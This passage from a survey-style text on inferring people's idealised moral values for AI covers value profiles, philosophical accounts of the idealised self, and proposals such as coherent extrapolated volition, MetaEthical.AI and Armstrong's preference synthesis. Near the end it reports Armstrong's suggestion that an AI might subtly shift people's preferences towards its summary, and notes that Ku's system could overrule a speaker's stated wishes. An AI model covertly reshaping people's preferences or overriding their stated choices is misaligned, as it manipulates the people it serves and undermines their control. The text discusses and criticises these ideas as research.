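Profiles can also make a language model's answers as varied as people's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* introduces such a method, *Dynamic Moral Profiling*. It starts from 1,618 dilemmas posted on Reddit and other users' explanations of their verdicts. The researchers estimated how often people mention each of 60 values when discussing a given topic. They then used those frequencies to draw random profiles, each with a few weighted values. They asked a model to judge each dilemma once for every human verdict, with a new profile each time.

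The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of model answers that rated it acceptable. The comparison group consists of different language models that answered without profiles.

| Dilemmas | Without profiles | With profiles |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,618 | 22 | 8 |
| Those that divided people most | 31 | 5 |
| 300 new ones | 24 | 11 |

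The new dilemmas are the fairest test because the researchers had not used them to build the list of values, though they came from the same forum as the earlier ones. Giving the model an age and a gender instead of values worked less well than using the group of models.

These profiles do not belong to real people, so even if they matched the population perfectly, they would not show what a particular speaker thinks or why.

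Simulating a real individual takes more information about them. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The simulated people matched the real people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, the simulation would match 68% of all their answers. This figure measures only agreement on answers. Interviews mostly record the reasons people state, so a simulation may repeat a person's rationalisations along with their views.

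All of these methods need a language model that can adopt a view described in a prompt, and training can weaken that ability. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individual choice versus loyalty to the group. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end of one dimension at a time, with 12 training runs per model, and tested them on questions left out of the training.

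The models soon favoured the trained side by default, as the researchers intended. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. This was mostly because they had become worse at recognising which of the two answers expressed the other side's view, rather than because they refused.

The loss was largely reversible. By the end of training, the Llama copies could almost never follow or recognise both sides, but a little extra training on recognition alone raised both abilities to over 90%. The copies mostly kept their trained default. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition questions and the instructions had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. They also made the training deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial developers combine many aims.

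A model trained never to blame patients for an addiction might therefore simulate a speaker from the fault type badly, even with an accurate profile of that speaker. The developer could check by giving the model the profile and pairs of answers about the transplant list, then asking which answer in each pair the speaker would give.

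## What an idealised self is, and which influences it leaves out

A value profile describes how a person judges now, mistakes included. If a speaker puts drinkers last on the transplant list because of outdated survival figures, an accurate model of that speaker will do the same. To work out what the speaker would claim without the mistake, an AI system needs a model of an *idealised self*, the same person without specified defects such as ignorance, bias or inconsistency. Proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, depend on some version of this idea. But someone has to specify the defects, and people disagree about what counts as one.

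Philosophers developed the idea of an idealised self mainly to explain what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) quotes two influential versions. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive as much correction "by facts and logic" as possible. Peter Railton defined a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they knew all the facts about themselves and their situation and made no errors in reasoning. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, traces such views to Henry Sidgwick and calls them "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

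### An adviser, not an example

People should not always do what their idealised selves would do. The actual speaker has good reason to look up the survival figures, but an idealised speaker would not look them up because they already know them.

Railton worded his theory to avoid this problem, in a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. He imagines that a person, A, becomes A+ by gaining complete and vivid knowledge of their own body, mind, history and circumstances. We then ask A+ what they would want A to want in A's actual situation, which may differ from what A+ wants for themselves. In Railton's example, Lonnie is ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will upset his stomach further. The informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

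Michael Smith, another philosopher, drew the same contrast in the 1990s between treating the idealised self as an example to copy and treating it as an adviser. Suppose a hospital invites the speaker to join the committee that ranks transplant patients. An idealised speaker who felt no disgust at drunkenness could judge drinkers fairly and would accept. But this idealised speaker knows that the actual speaker feels disgust and can't set it aside, so might advise the actual speaker to decline, or to read only files that leave out the patients' drinking.

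Railton's theory doesn't fit moral claims exactly because, as he explains in *Facts and Values* (2003), it is about non-moral goodness, such as what kind of life is good for someone to lead. The speaker whose sister needs a kidney might be better off under whichever rule gets the sister one soonest, but that doesn't make the rule fair. Smith's theory fits better because it covers what people have reason to do in general. Smith also expected fully rational people to agree about this, so on his view two speakers who now disagree about drinkers would give the same verdict once idealised. If he is wrong, an AI system could idealise both speakers perfectly and still face the same disagreement.

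An idealised self differs from the "ideal self" in psychology, which Tory Higgins's 1987 theory defines as the person someone hopes to become. The theory contrasts this with the "ought self", the person they feel obliged to be. People tend to feel sad or disappointed when they fall short of their ideal self, and anxious when they fall short of their ought self. A false belief about addiction might lead a speaker to hope to become a tougher person who wastes no pity on drinkers. People can describe their ideal self in a questionnaire, but they can only guess what they would think if they had all the facts.

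Psychologists have also used "ideal self" as one name for a third idea, the part of a person that seems most authentic (Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, *The True Self*).

### Three corrections to one claim

Suppose four influences determine whether a speaker puts drinkers last for kidney transplants, and each has an invented number. The belief that drinkers die sooner after a transplant adds 4, disgust at drunkenness adds 3, the wish to look responsible to the people in the room adds 2, and the belief that sick people should have equal chances subtracts 4. The speaker puts drinkers last whenever the total is above 0.

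| What the investigator removes | Total | What the speaker would claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 5 | Drinkers should go last |
| The false belief about survival | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | Drinkers should go last |
| The false belief and disgust | 2 − 4 = −2 | Drinkers should not go last |
| The false belief and the wish to impress | 3 − 4 = −1 | Drinkers should not go last |
| All three | −4 | Drinkers should not go last |

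Hardly anyone would object to correcting the survival figures. A speaker who cites survival already accepts that the claim should depend on how long patients really live, so the correction applies the speaker's own standard. People can still disagree about which figures are right, but more research could settle that. In this example, however, correcting the figures doesn't change the claim. The idealised speaker's claim depends entirely on whether the investigator also removes something else.

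Removing disgust is much more controversial. The American bioethicist Leon Kass argued in the 1990s that repugnance can express wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. If he is right, an idealised speaker without disgust would have lost a way of noticing what matters. It is also unclear how much disgust to remove. A person who felt none at all might also react less strongly to cruelty and corruption, and would then differ from the speaker in far more than their view of drinkers.

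If the wish to impress affected only what the speaker says aloud, removing it would reveal an opinion they already hold in private. But if the speaker came to believe the claim because others approved of it, removing the wish means working out what they would have believed otherwise. The wish may also be hard to separate from things the speaker values, such as deserving a friend's trust.

Perhaps the speaker should decide which influences are defects. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Betty, who feels passionate about a cause because she wants to impress people. If Betty would give up the cause on learning this, she would be making the correction herself. Likewise, an investigator could tell a speaker that disgust was behind their claim and ask whether they still stood by it. This seems fairer than letting the investigator decide, but the speaker might answer differently in front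 of a different audience, and the investigator would then need to decide which answer to believe.

### The debunking argument

People who think the idealised self should leave out disgust often support this with a *debunking argument*, which uses a claim's origin to cast doubt on it. Applied to the speaker, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Causal premise:* disgust at drunkenness caused the claim that drinkers should go last.
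2. *Tracking premise:* disgust at drunkenness does not track what matters morally when hospitals allocate kidneys.
3. *Conclusion:* the claim deserves less weight.

The claim could still be true, because drinkers might deserve lower priority for some reason the speaker has never considered. But the speaker's conviction would no longer be much evidence for the claim.

Experiments can test the causal premise. The premise is false if the speaker also blames drinkers and would have made the claim because of that blame alone.

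Experiments can only partly test the tracking premise. An influence tracks something if it would have pushed the speaker towards a different claim had that thing been different. If researchers found that people feel equally disgusted whether a drinker would live two more years or 20, and whether or not the drinker could have stopped, they would know that disgust doesn't track survival or self-control. But this is a reason to discount disgust only if survival and self-control are what matter, which no experiment can show.

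Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, has used arguments of this kind about the trolley cases. People object more to pushing someone off a bridge by hand than to dropping them through a trapdoor with a switch. Greene holds that using muscular force makes no moral difference, so people should place less trust in their stronger objection to pushing. He argues more generally that such emotional reactions support many judgments about rights and duties, and that people should give more weight to consequences.

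The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the moral conclusion depends on the assumption that muscular force is morally irrelevant, which no brain scan could show. He added that anyone who already accepts this assumption can dismiss the stronger objection to pushing without knowing which part of the brain produced it. Greene has answered that science still contributes, because people may not know that muscular force affects their judgments until an experiment shows it.

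Both points seem right, and how much the assumption matters depends on the influence. Most jurors would discard their verdicts if they learned that the order of the patients on a form had swayed them, because almost nobody thinks the order matters. The view that order is irrelevant is itself a moral one, but an investigator can safely assume it. Physical contact is a less clear case, because people in the experiment by Cushman, Young and Hauser cited it to justify their verdicts. An investigator who assumes that disgust at drunkenness is irrelevant takes a side in the dispute about drinkers.

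In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street published a debunking argument that doesn't rely on assumptions about particular influences, such as disgust or muscular force. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, such as caring for their children. Street argues that if there were moral truths that didn't depend on anyone's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for natural selection to have led people to them. She takes this as a reason to think that values do depend on attitudes. But her argument applies just as much to the wish to save as many years of life as possible, so an AI system can't use it to decide which of a speaker's attitudes to leave out.

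Guy Kahane described a similar problem in 2011. When someone uses evolution to debunk a few moral views, it often also helps to explain the views they want to keep. Kahane pointed out that these arguments assume there is an independent truth for attitudes to track. A person who accepts Street's conclusion that there is no such truth can't object that disgust fails to track it. They could object that disgust conflicts with the speaker's other attitudes, such as the belief that nobody is to blame for an illness. But the speaker might resolve the conflict by giving up that belief and keeping the disgust.

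Whether the tracking premise holds for the wish to impress depends on the audience. A speaker who wants to look responsible to transplant surgeons has a reason to get the survival figures right, because surgeons would notice a mistake. The same wish could lead to careless claims among friends who enjoy hearing people condemn drinkers.

### Comparing lives from the inside

Many ideal advisor theories require the idealised person to appreciate what each option would be like to live through, as well as know the correct survival figures. For a claim about kidneys, that might include years on dialysis or a life of addiction. Rosati raises two objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review of her paper.

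The first is about authority. To understand how their bluntness hurts their friends, an idealised person needs enough empathy to feel the friends' discomfort. If the actual person lacks that empathy, they may not care what their idealised self wants for them. Norlin compares this to a person who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of themselves wants them to order chocolate pie. A speaker with no sympathy for drinkers could similarly dismiss a kinder version of themselves as somebody else.

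Norlin replies that it is an empirical question whether real people would care about their adviser's wishes. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting people's personal ideals among their motivations. On that view, a speaker who feels little sympathy for drinkers already has a reason to listen if they would like to be more sympathetic, but not if they have no such ideal.

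Rosati's other objection is that no single mind could compare different lives. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating either one leaves a person's tastes as they were. Choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is different, because each develops some sensibilities and stifles others. A person would have to be sympathetic to appreciate the first life fully and insensitive to appreciate the second. Rosati argues that an adviser who could be both would have no stable personality from which to prefer one life to the other.

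In a related objection, David Sobel argued in 1994 that some experiences depend on not having had others. Someone who remembers 30 years of heavy drinking can't also know what it is like never to have wanted a drink. Sobel considered whether the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before the next and recover all the memories at the end. But the adviser would then be judging while in shock from suddenly remembering thousands of lives, and it is hard to see why anyone should defer to a judgment made in that state.

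Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests a more modest theory, in which full information means everything the person is *capable* of knowing. Rosati might accept this, since she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

The modest version would be enough to correct a speaker's survival figures, because that correction doesn't require living anyone else's life. Learning what addiction is like is a harder case. An idealised speaker who understood addiction from the inside might well become more lenient, as smokers were in the study by Ubel and colleagues. This change could distort the speaker's values instead of correcting them, and June Ku's proposal for computing idealised values includes a safeguard against distortion.

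### Why correct an attitude at all?

Railton observed that people start to doubt a desire when they feel they know too little or are not thinking clearly. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) quotes this observation and adapts a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is something good for a person because their idealised self would choose it, or would their idealised self choose it because it is good?

David Enoch, also in 2005, turned this question into an objection. A person who wants to know the time has a reason to check that their watch has a charged battery, because the watch is supposed to match a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch *made* it noon by pointing to noon, a flat battery could never make it wrong. Enoch argues that, similarly, if attitudes track independent values, it makes sense to improve the conditions in which people form them. But a philosopher who thinks that attitudes create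 values needs a different reason to improve those conditions.

One reply is that people can be wrong about what they value even if nothing outside them makes it valuable. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is a robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Sobel similarly argued, in reply to Enoch, that information gives people a more accurate idea of the options they are choosing between. *Normative Reasons* compares this to colour. Even if a lemon is yellow only because of how it looks to people, we can still insist on good light before deciding what colour it is. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, pointing out again that philosophers who base moral truths on people's responses rarely count every response, and privilege some of them.

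The replies work well for the survival figures. The speaker cares about years of life, and how many years a drinker would gain doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, so the speaker is like someone with a faulty watch. But if the speaker's values are just the speaker's attitudes, and disgust is one of those attitudes, we need some further reason to treat disgust as a fault like the watch's flat battery. The colour comparison doesn't provide one, because people agree much more about what counts as good light than about which feelings distort a moral judgment.

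### Observers' values and the "true self"

Developers might try to avoid these disputes by asking ordinary people what a speaker values deep down. Psychologists have studied how people decide what belongs to the *true self*, the part of a person that seems most authentic.

In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave observers descriptions of people who had changed and asked whether each change came from the person's true self. Observers were more likely to say it did when the change was for the better. In another study, the observers' own moral values affected which changes they attributed to the true self.

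The original studies had only 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated them with 803 Americans. Participants read about changes in the behaviour of someone "different from you in almost every way" and attributed each change to the person's true self, to their "surface self" (what the person had learned from society or other people) or to neither.

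On average, participants attributed 68% of the good changes to the true self, 54% of the bad ones and 36% of morally neutral ones, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. In a story about alcoholism, 65% of participants said the change came from the true self when the person changed for the better, but only 35% did when the person changed for the worse.

The pattern had exceptions. When a boss changed, participants more often attributed the bad change (59%) than the good change (44%) to the boss's true self, although their ratings on a separate scale still slightly favoured the good change. Some participants also found the abrupt changes in the stories confusing.

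Strohminger and colleagues report that even people with a low opinion of humanity think the true self is good, and that researchers have found the same belief in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. They conclude that people are unwilling to see others as "bad deep down". Lee and Feldman's figures suggest a weaker conclusion, since participants attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self.

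The effect of politics was clearer. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how far a change came from something that had always been deep within the person. Four changes were in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and four were in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious.

| Observers | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
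|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives read the same stories, so the difference between their ratings reflects the observers rather than the people in the stories.

Observers may not be looking for what a person would endorse on reflection. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) discusses Sandra, who craves heroin but wishes she didn't. Many people think the craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by the fact that she rejects it. In a reversed case, Sandra feels an aversion to heroin but wishes she could take it and fit in with her friends. People tend to think this aversion does belong to her true self, even though she rejects it.

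In a third case, Sandra longs to study one subject but believes on reflection that she should study another. Neither choice seems morally better. Knobe says, without giving figures in the post, that most people attribute the longing, not the considered view, to her true self. If he is right, asking people what someone values "deep down" could produce the opposite answer to asking what that person would conclude after careful thought.

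### Training a system on these judgments

Suppose a developer pays people to read claims about the transplant list and label what each speaker really values. No experiment described here has tested this exact task, but labellers who think it cruel to blame drinkers would probably decide that a harsh speaker is compassionate deep down. Labellers who prize personal responsibility might decide that a lenient speaker privately agrees with them. A system trained on either group's labels would present the labellers' opinions as the speaker's own. It might then overrule what the speaker said, treating those opinions as the speaker's deeper wishes.

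As with judgments about motives, averaging the answers of labellers from both sides might not remove the bias. If we pool the liberals and conservatives in Lee and Feldman's study, the average rating is 5.92 for liberal changes and 5.49 for conservative ones. A system trained on those averages would treat liberal values as more authentic by 0.43 points. Most of that gap exists because nearly twice as many liberals as conservatives took part, and with equal numbers it would be only 0.08.

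Using a language model as the labeller might not help either. The models that Wu and Shi tested judged motives more charitably than people did, so they might also overestimate the good in a speaker's true self.

Developers could test for the bias by reversing the stories, as Knobe did with Sandra. Half the labellers would read about a speaker who feels disgust at drinkers but wants to stop feeling it, and the other half about a speaker who feels sympathy for drinkers but wants to stop feeling it. If labellers said that the sympathy was authentic and the disgust was not, they would be judging the feelings themselves rather than the speaker's attitude towards those feelings.

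Labellers could also predict something that developers can check, such as what the speaker would say about drinkers after reading accurate survival figures. Developers could show the speaker the figures and compare the answer with the predictions. It would be harder to check a prediction of what the speaker would say if they felt no disgust. Even if a drug or a training course reduced the speaker's disgust, people who trust disgust would say that the speaker's judgment had got worse.

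## Proposals for computing what a person would value on reflection

To work out what the speaker would say about drinkers after reflection, a system needs a list of defects, a way to remove them, an order for removing them, and a rule for when to stop. Some researchers have tried to define this calculation for a future AI with complete information about a person's brain, while others have built rougher versions from interviews and surveys.

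### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which sets out a goal for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. It begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

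In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend theories based on idealised preferences rather than current desires. They point out that people's current desires conflict, both within one person and between people. A powerful AI that tried to satisfy as many of these desires as possible might also find it easiest to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

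Yudkowsky's extrapolation makes four changes to the person. The last column applies them to the transplant list.

| Change | What the system has to predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | What the person would want with the facts right | The speaker learns that drinkers survive as long as other patients |
| Thought faster | What they would conclude with more time or intelligence | The speaker notices that they would never put a reckless skier last |
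| Were more the person they wished they were | How they would judge after changing what they dislike in themselves | The speaker loses the disgust, if they wish they didn't feel it |
| Had grown up farther together | How their views would develop among other people | The speaker argues for years with surgeons, patients and drinkers' families |

Another example about Fred resembles the case of disgust. He decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the stated reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The system predicts that this hope will grow stronger, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

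All the grounds for discounting the hatred come from Fred himself. The same method would discount disgust at drunkenness if the speaker wishes they didn't feel it, but keep it if the speaker trusts it, as Leon Kass might. This seems better than asking observers what the speaker is like deep down. Still, Fred's case is easy because nearly every reader wants Steve to live. If Fred pitied Steve but wished to be more ruthless, and that wish grew stronger over the years, the same steps would remove the pity. Yudkowsky hopes extrapolation will bring out the best in people, but admits he isn't sure it will.

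He also describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. The speaker's later view might depend on which of two persuasive doctors they happened to meet first.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. The speaker might feel guilty if drinkers went last and cheated if they didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The speaker would readily accept corrected survival figures, but might need years of education and argument before agreeing to ignore disgust. They might never understand the conclusions of a vastly more intelligent version of themselves.

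When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He also wants it to need more certainty to act on people's behalf than to hold back. He sets a stricter rule for ordinary people, because they extrapolate each other's wishes badly and like to interfere. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept the friend's decision.

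The proposal is meant for humanity as a whole, so the system would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the system would not simply follow the majority. Yudkowsky was already revising these rules when he published them.

He does not specify the calculation, calling it "something complicated" that takes in knowledge of Fred's brain and produces Fred's volition. He says it should use only those parts of Fred's personality that Fred would want it to use. But a system needs some procedure for working out what Fred would want before it can work out which procedure he would want it to use. Different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each of which would yield itself as the procedure Fred would want.

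It is also unclear how anyone would check the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI acted, but left open whether the system would need one. A judge's horror might be a poor guide, because an American from 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000, including things that most people now regard as moral progress. If a system reported that the speaker would come to give drinkers *priority*, the speaker's outrage would be weak evidence against it, and there would be little other evidence to consult.

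### MetaEthical.AI, step by step

June Ku tried to write the missing calculation as a computer program, MetaEthical.AI. In November 2019 she published a more readable outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. Nobody could run the program on a real brain, because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. A causal model shows what would happen if someone intervened on part of a system. A causal model of the speaker's brain would show how it responds to the words "this patient drinks", and how it would respond if the speaker had read the survival figures or felt no disgust. The program would therefore have more information than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knew only the person's behaviour.

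Next, the system translates brain activity into beliefs, preferences and decisions. For example, it might represent the speaker as believing that drinkers die sooner and wanting kidneys to last. To check the translation, it can let the brain run for a moment, translate the result into a decision, and compare that with the decision that follows from the beliefs and preferences it translated at the start. If the two decisions always match, the translation fits the brain's causal structure.

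Many translations could pass, so Ku's program chooses the one that best meets four further conditions:

- *Compression:* it describes the workings of the brain much more briefly than a list of every cause and effect would.
- *Coherence:* the person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.
- *Instrumental rationality:* the person's decisions serve their preferences, given their beliefs.
- *Ambition:* beliefs, preferences and decisions explain as much of the brain's activity as possible.

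These are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. They count against interpreting the speaker as perverse or as wanting nothing, but they may also make a real speaker seem more rational than they are. The speaker's decisions look rational if the system translates disgust as a preference for keeping kidneys from drinkers, and look like mistakes if it translates disgust as interference. A system that favours rational translations will tend to choose the preference, even if interference is the right translation.

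The system must also work out what the speaker's thoughts are about. Ku begins with sensations and builds other concepts from them by logic and causation, so "drunkenness" might mean whatever causes a certain group of sights, sounds and smells. Two speakers may both want the list to be "fair" but have different rules in mind, and the system has to detect this before it can compare them.

Then it looks for *higher-order preferences*, which are preferences about what to value or how to decide. The speaker might hold that people should learn about those they judge, or that a feeling shouldn't count against a patient unless there is a reason behind it. Ku doesn't specify which of these preferences people have, but suspects that they amount to some form of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two fit together.

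Ku first tried to extract these standards and apply them directly, but came to think that the brain is too messy for that. Her program instead simulates all the ways the person's life could continue. It weights each continuation by how well it meets the person's own standards, how free it is of unrelated distortion, and how likely it is. The table shows three continuations of the speaker. Its numbers are invented, and multiplying the three scores is an assumption about how the program combines them.

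| Continuation | Meets own standards | Free of distortion | Likelihood | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the figures, befriends a recovering drinker and drops the claim | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 51% |
| Carries on as before | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 43% |
| Falls in with people who despise drinkers and becomes harsher | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6% |

For the first row, the product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.144, which is 51% of the three products' sum, 0.282. The program treats the continuations rather like different people and looks for a compromise between them, instead of adopting the values of the one with the greatest weight.

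The result depends on how the system treats the friendship. The speaker may have been applying their own standard that people should learn about those they judge. Or they may have come to like one drinker and then the rest by mere association, which Ku counts as a distortion. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the first continuation's share to 41% and raise the second's to 51%.

Finally, the program looks for a compromise between different people's idealised values. Ku's outline used each person's ranking of outcomes, but a reader pointed out that a ranking doesn't show whether someone would prefer the middle outcome or a coin toss between the best and the worst. For example, someone who prefers "drinkers go last" to "everyone waits equally", and that to "drinkers go first", might or might not choose the coin toss over equal waiting. Ku agreed and said she would probably have to include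 gambles in the rankings.

### Distortion or personality?

In the same forum discussion, one reader questioned what counts as a distortion, objecting that "One person's bias may be another person's taste". The reader added that distortions make up much of what is unique about people, and that without them everyone might converge on the same perfectly rational person.

Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. She doesn't expect all minds to share the same standards, but she thinks people's standards overlap a good deal. Even people with identical standards could remain different, because a standard can take into account what a person is like now. A speaker who is blunt and hard to impress could therefore stay that way after idealisation.

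However, her definition covers only changes, and the speaker already feels the disgust. The system would remove it only if it conflicted with the speaker's standards. Many people have probably never formed a standard about disgust, and for them Ku's method would depend on what the simulated speakers decide once the question comes up. The standards may also have causes of their own, as when someone learns from friends that "real compassion means being tough" and then judges every later change of mind by that rule.

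Another reader similarly worried that status and social surroundings shape people's moral views far more than any fundamental standard does. Some people may even want to protect their views from further reflection. Ku accepts that status distorts people's views and says her method avoids the distortion by following only correct reasoning. In her theory, a conscious wish counts for little unless it fits the standards the person implicitly uses in reflection. So if the speaker insisted on never reconsidering the claim about drinkers, the system could disregard the request. This might protect the speaker from their friends' influence, but it would also let the system overrule them using standards they couldn't state.

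Ku prefers this to simulating a whole person who thinks for a very long time, as Paul Christiano proposed in 2012. She worries that the simulated person would keep the original person's biases and might slowly go mad or turn into someone else. Her program also simulates people, so it has the same risk, which the weights are meant to limit.

### Brains or ordinary data

A third reader doubted that a system should look for preferences inside the brain. He suggested that it could instead infer them from all kinds of human data and treat them as part of a useful model of the person. He compared a desire to a thermostat's switch. The same switch warms a room if connected to a heater and cools the room if connected to an air conditioner, so nobody can tell what the thermostat is for by examining only the switch.

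Ku answered that a practical system would use shortcuts and data about people's lives, but that building one still requires an accurate account of what it is meant to approximate. In the transplant list example, a developer with interview transcripts and a few hundred choices would need some definition of the target to ask whether these are good evidence of the speaker's higher-order standards. But the developer couldn't measure how far off the answer is with a definition that nobody can compute.

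The reader also pointed out that a being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict every word the speaker says without mentioning beliefs or wants. Whether beliefs and wants belong to the best explanation of a brain therefore depends on who needs the explanation. The reader would tell such a being to model him by his own standards for what counts as a belief or a want. Ku's criteria are one person's attempt to write such standards down.

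About 42% of the procedures in Ku's program had an automated test, which can show that the code does what she intended. To find out whether she intended the right thing, she would check the program's theory against what people mean by "ought", make the system show its reasoning, and see how well it solves unrelated philosophical problems.

### Building values from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate values from errors, and in 2019 Armstrong proposed his own approach to this problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference and people supply the assumptions.

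Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models. A *partial preference* compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. He acknowledges that calling these comparisons "preferences" is a choice.

An AI could collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions. For instance, it could ask the speaker to imagine two patients who are alike except that one drinks. It should not show an hour-long film about addiction first, because the film could create the preference the AI was trying to find. The AI would then group similar partial preferences, extend them to new cases and add them up, weighted by strength. Preferences about one's own preferences, which Armstrong calls *meta-preferences*, raise or lower the strength of the others.

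The previous section gave four influences on whether the speaker puts drinkers last: the belief about survival (+4), disgust (+3), the wish to look responsible (+2) and the belief in equal chances (−4). Armstrong would replace a preference that rests on a false belief with the aim behind it, which here is that kidneys should last as long as possible. That aim adds nothing to the total once the speaker accepts that survival figures don't differ. Suppose the speaker also has a meta-preference against judging patients by disgust. A strong one that cuts disgust from 3 to 1 makes the total 0 + 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so drinkers do not go last. If it is weak and cuts disgust only to 2.5, the total is 0.5 and drinkers still go last.

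Armstrong wants a usable summary of what a person values now, with factual mistakes removed, whereas Yudkowsky and Ku propose finding what the person would value after long reflection. Armstrong accepts that the summary of a bigoted or selfish person's values will be bigoted or selfish. Someone who cares a great deal about having consistent principles will get a more idealised result, because that concern is itself one of their preferences.

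Extending the preferences to new cases may be the hardest part. One reader pointed out that a person can value happy experiences without knowing which physical systems have experiences. The speaker who wants patients to take responsibility for their choices has a similar problem with addiction, since sorting the speaker's past answers won't determine whether a craving is a choice. Armstrong replied to the reader that this difficulty belongs to an earlier stage, where the system works out what a person's concepts refer to, and agreed that standard machine learning was inadequate for it.

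People may also reject the result *because* a machine produced it. Armstrong expects many to answer "no!" when an AI tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving them in building the summary of their preferences and perhaps, if the AI's designers are confident that it is safe, letting the AI subtly shift their preferences towards the summary. A reader objected that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less. Also, if the AI changes people until they agree with its summary, their agreement no longer shows that the summary was right.

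Armstrong defines success as avoiding disasters, so several different summaries of the speaker's values might all be adequate, as long as none leads to an outcome that people would clearly recognise as terrible. This standard is sensible for a powerful AI, but it helps little with the transplant list, where neither answer about drinkers is an obvious catastrophe.

### Correcting the answers people give

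In 2021, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg proposed a method for moral decisions in medicine that needs no brain scans, with kidney allocation as their test case. Researchers would ask people which features of a patient should matter, have them choose between patients, and build a model of those choices. They would then correct the model for people's ignorance, confusion and bias.

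The corrections could change the model's results for the speaker from the kidney studies. With a weight of −0.40 on each daily drink, the model gave patient A, who had three drinks a day, a 40% chance of being chosen. Suppose that accurate information about addiction and survival shrinks the weight to −0.25. The contributions would then add up to 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.05, and the chance would rise to 51%. If the speaker also says that drinking shouldn't count at all, the researchers could set its weight to 0, and the chance would be 69%.

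The second correction assumes that when people's principles conflict with their choices, the principles are right. That is often reasonable, for example if someone says that race should not matter and then favours patients of their own race. But in interviews by Keswani and colleagues, which Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on, one person said that working hours shouldn't count and then changed their mind while choosing between patients. If an investigator had treated the earlier principle as final and removed working hours from that person's model, the model would have lost a consideration the person had just discovered.

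Developers can test the correction for ignorance by giving speakers the information they lacked and comparing their new choices with the model's predictions. This test doesn't work for the correction for bias, because a real, persistent bias will keep influencing a speaker's choices, so a corrected model should predict those choices less well than the original. Developers could instead show the speaker what both models recommend and ask which model they would want a hospital to use. The answer would show which model the speaker endorses, though the presence of an audience could influence what they say.

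### Asking people which values are wiser

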